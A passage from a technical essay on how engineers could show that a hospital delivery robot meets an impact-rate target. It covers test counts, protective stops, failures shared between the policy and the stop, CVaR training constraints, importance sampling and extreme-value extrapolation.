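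An assessor who already has good reason to trust the system can test it less. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a cautious form of Bayesian inference that could reduce the testing of automated cars to a feasible amount if confidence in the car is already fairly high. That confidence needs its own evidence. If ten earlier robots from the same development process had all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would still give the next robot a 1/12 probability of missing its target, and someone would first have to establish that the other ten had met theirs.

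The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent, and repeated deliveries down the same corridor may not be. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that this assumption is sometimes conservative and sometimes not. When tests may be correlated, a record with no failures can give less confidence than a record with a few, because the absence of failures might mean either that the system is reliable or that the tests kept repeating one easy case.

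### Adding a protective stop

A protective stop can reduce the amount of testing if it fails independently of the policy. Someone is then hit only when the policy fails and the stop fails too:

P(impact) = P(policy fails) × P(stop fails)

With a stop that fails once in 1,000 demands, the policy can fail as often as once in 10,000 deliveries and still meet the target, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. By the rule of three, 30,000 deliveries without a policy failure would support that rate, and the fleet makes that many in three days. The test is also much safer with the stop, which should catch nearly all the policy's failures. With the present policy, 30,000 deliveries would produce about 30 demands on the stop and probably no impacts.

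The engineers also need evidence for the stop's failure probability. A performance level isn't enough, because it doesn't count cases where a working sensor fails to detect a person. They could test the stop by pushing a dummy in front of the robot 2,995 times. But if the policy and the stop each pass at 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 90% confidence that both meet their limits. For 95% overall, they would need about 36,900 deliveries and 3,690 stop tests, all without a failure.

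These tests save so much effort only because of the multiplication. Suppose that 1% of policy failures have a cause that also disables the stop. For example, both devices might use laser scanners that can't detect glass. The total becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per delivery

This is eleven times the target, or about four hard impacts a year across the fleet. To meet the target despite the shared cause, the engineers would have to limit policy failures to about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per delivery. Showing that they had done so would take 330,000 deliveries without a failure.

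The two devices can fail together even if they share no parts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version of a program fails, another version is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of deliveries go through dim corridors. The policy fails in 1% of those deliveries and never elsewhere, which gives the permitted 10⁻⁴ overall. The stop misses one person in ten in dim corridors and nobody elsewhere, so a test with dummies in randomly chosen deliveries would find a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Each device meets its limit. But every policy failure happens in a dim corridor, where the stop misses one person in ten, so the true impact rate is 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the target.

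Experiments with software confirm that such failures are common. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that using different versions improves reliability, but that researchers disagree about how much.

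### Testing whether the layers are independent

The 30,000 clean deliveries contain no policy failures, so the engineers can't use them to measure how the stop would perform after one. To show directly that the stop misses at most one real policy failure in 1,000, they would need to see it catch about 3,000 without a miss. At one failure in 10,000 deliveries, that would take about 30 million deliveries, the number they were trying to avoid.

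Butler and Finelli prove this point for software with three voting versions. If the whole system must fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair of versions must fail together less often than that, and only an equally long test can measure such a rate directly. They also show how a shorter test can mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true rate is at least 10⁻⁵. Werling and colleagues run the same risk when they multiply the miss rates of BMW's three sensors.

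The hospital's engineers can get indirect evidence more easily. They could collect policy failures in a simulator, recreate each one on a test track with a dummy, and check whether the stop works. The collected failures must resemble the ones that will occur in the hospital, because the track tests would omit any failure mode missing from the simulator.

### From the policy's share to alpha and the cost limit

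The policy's share of the target is 10⁻⁴ failures per delivery. For training, the engineers give a delivery a cost of 1 if the policy would have hit someone without the stop, and 0 otherwise. If they counted only actual impacts while the stop was active, the policy could learn to rely on the stop.

As shown earlier, a CVaR constraint on an undiscounted all-or-nothing cost caps the failure probability at α × d, so any alpha and cost limit whose product is 10⁻⁴ will do:

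| Alpha | Cost limit d | Permitted policy failures per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |

A chance constraint with a budget of 10⁻⁴ per delivery gives the same cap.

The engineers should aim for a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, because a policy that fails at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing its acceptance test of 30,000 deliveries without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its true failure probability must be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. The product of alpha and the limit would then have to be about 29 times smaller than in the table.

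Training batches also have to contain enough failures to estimate the risk. Even at the looser rate of 10⁻⁴, a batch of 10,000 episodes contains about one failure on average, and 37% of batches contain none. With alpha at 0.05, the tail holds 500 episodes. The estimated CVaR is 0 if the batch has no failures, 0.002 if it has one and 0.004 if it has two, so a policy exactly at the limit can appear by chance to be safe or to have twice the allowed risk. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures, or nearly a million episodes for each version of the policy, and lowering alpha doesn't help, as before.

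Constraining a quantile has the same difficulty. Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train spacecraft controllers by simulating many runs, sorting the results and checking the value at the required quantile. With a budget of 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) and 1,000 runs, that quantile would be the worst run. Even if the worst run met the constraint, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the violation rate. Chaudhary and colleagues say the credibility of their guarantees depends on the simulator, the assumed uncertainties and the accuracy of the estimated quantiles.

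### Learning from events that are rarer than the batch

*Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (Birbil and Chi, 2026) proves that any method based on independent random samples needs a number of samples inversely proportional to the violation rate. To do better, engineers have to steer the sampling towards violations or use known structure. Birbil and Chi use the structure of a decision system whose steps are all linear and whose input errors are normally distributed to calculate the violation probability near a given input without sampling. A neural network policy isn't linear, so the hospital's engineers need other methods, each of which adds an assumption.

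The engineers can use a graded cost, which penalizes near misses as well as impacts. If there are 100 near misses for every impact, a batch of 10,000 episodes with about one impact contains about 100 near misses, enough to guide training. This assumes that whatever reduces near misses also reduces impacts. But a policy could learn to give more room to people it detects, which would remove most near misses, and still hit everyone it fails to detect. The simple relation between alpha, the cost limit and the failure rate also no longer holds with a graded cost.

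Importance sampling lets the engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for this with a likelihood ratio, as CeSoR does in training. Suppose someone steps out of a doorway in 1% of deliveries, and the policy fails in 1% of those deliveries and never in the others. If the engineers simulate only doorway deliveries, a batch of 10,000 contains about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁴. Acceptance testing in the simulator also needs fewer episodes, because about 300 doorway episodes without a failure now support the limit that previously took 30,000 deliveries.

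The result depends on knowing how often people step out of doorways. If the true share is 3%, the failure rate is three times the estimate. The result also depends on whether the engineers found all the dangerous conditions. If the policy also failed in one ordinary delivery in 10,000, the true rate would be about twice the estimate, and the sample would contain none of those failures.

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) shows why engineers need the likelihood ratio when they search for failures. Kim first spread 10,000 simulated trials of a robot arm evenly over conditions such as friction and object weight, then ran another 10,000 under conditions where the arm succeeded 30–70% of the time. The arm failed in 67% of the first set and 36% of the second. Both sets help map where the controller fails, but neither percentage predicts its failure rate in a factory, because the trials didn't sample conditions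 as often as they occur there.

Every simulated estimate also depends on the simulator. Kim tested one version of the GR00T N1.6 model in two simulators. The model succeeded in 97.65% of trials on a standard benchmark in the first and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in the second. Kim attributes the gap to the change of simulator, but the tasks also appear to differ.

Engineers can reduce the computation a simulation needs by using a fast approximate model to decide which cases to run through an accurate one. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Risk-averse design optimization with CVaR constraints via multifidelity tail-region correction*, point out that an approximation fitted to the whole distribution can be accurate on average and still wrong in the tail. They therefore run the accurate model mainly on cases that might be in the tail, and use the results to correct the approximation there. For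 a framework of ten bars, this took 72 to 274 times fewer accurate runs than the versions of importance sampling they tried. The method assumes that the fast model can identify which cases might be in the tail.

**Extreme-value extrapolation.** Engineers can also fit a curve to the worst outcomes they have seen and extend it to outcomes they haven't. For many distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow

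P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ).

Suppose the robot comes within 20 centimetres of someone in 100 of 10,000 deliveries. The excess is how far it goes beyond that threshold, so an excess of 20 centimetres is an impact. With a scale of 4 centimetres, the estimates are:

| Shape ξ | Estimated impacts per 10,000 deliveries |
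|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 |

With 100 close passes, the 95% range for the shape would be roughly −0.2 to 0.2, which is too wide to distinguish a robot that never hits anyone from one that hits people three times as often as the policy's share allows.

Even with far more data, the method still assumes that impacts are more extreme versions of close passes. This is reasonable for floods, where more of the same process produces a higher river. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually fails because of particular combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too great. A robot that mistakes a glass door for open space may hit the person behind it without having made a close pass there before.

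### Whether the calculation gives false precision

A critic could object that the derivation is misleading because it turns a target of 10⁻⁷ into an alpha of 0.05 and a limit of 0.002, which look like engineering tolerances, although nobody has measured how often the policy and the stop fail together. Butler and Finelli would sympathise. They see only two options for systems with such strict targets: accept less demanding targets or give up on proving reliability by experiment. They find neither appealing.

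Others defend the use of numbers. Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers quantify other risks, though they conclude that nobody can yet demonstrate that software meets the strictest requirements. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability estimates help to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He shows that such estimates are possible in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that they are practical in every case.

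The better defence of the hospital's calculation is that it shows which assumption matters most. The engineers can change one assumption at a time and recalculate the result:

| Change to the assumptions | Hard impacts per million robot-hours |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 12 deliveries an hour instead of 10 | 1.2 |
| Policy fails twice as often | 2 |
| Stop fails twice as often | 2 |
| 1% of policy failures also disable the stop | 11 |
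| All policy failures occur in dim corridors, where the stop misses one person in ten | 100 |

Doubling either device's failure rate doubles the number of impacts, but a small overlap between their failures multiplies it by eleven. The engineers would therefore gain more from using a different kind of sensor in the stop than from estimating the policy's failure rate more precisely.

The engineers could also make the result depend less on the overlap. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that engineers can't determine accurately. For the hospital, this could mean a lighter, slower and padded robot that can't hit anyone hard even when the policy and the stop both fail. The engineers could check that by driving it into a dummy at full speed and measuring the force.
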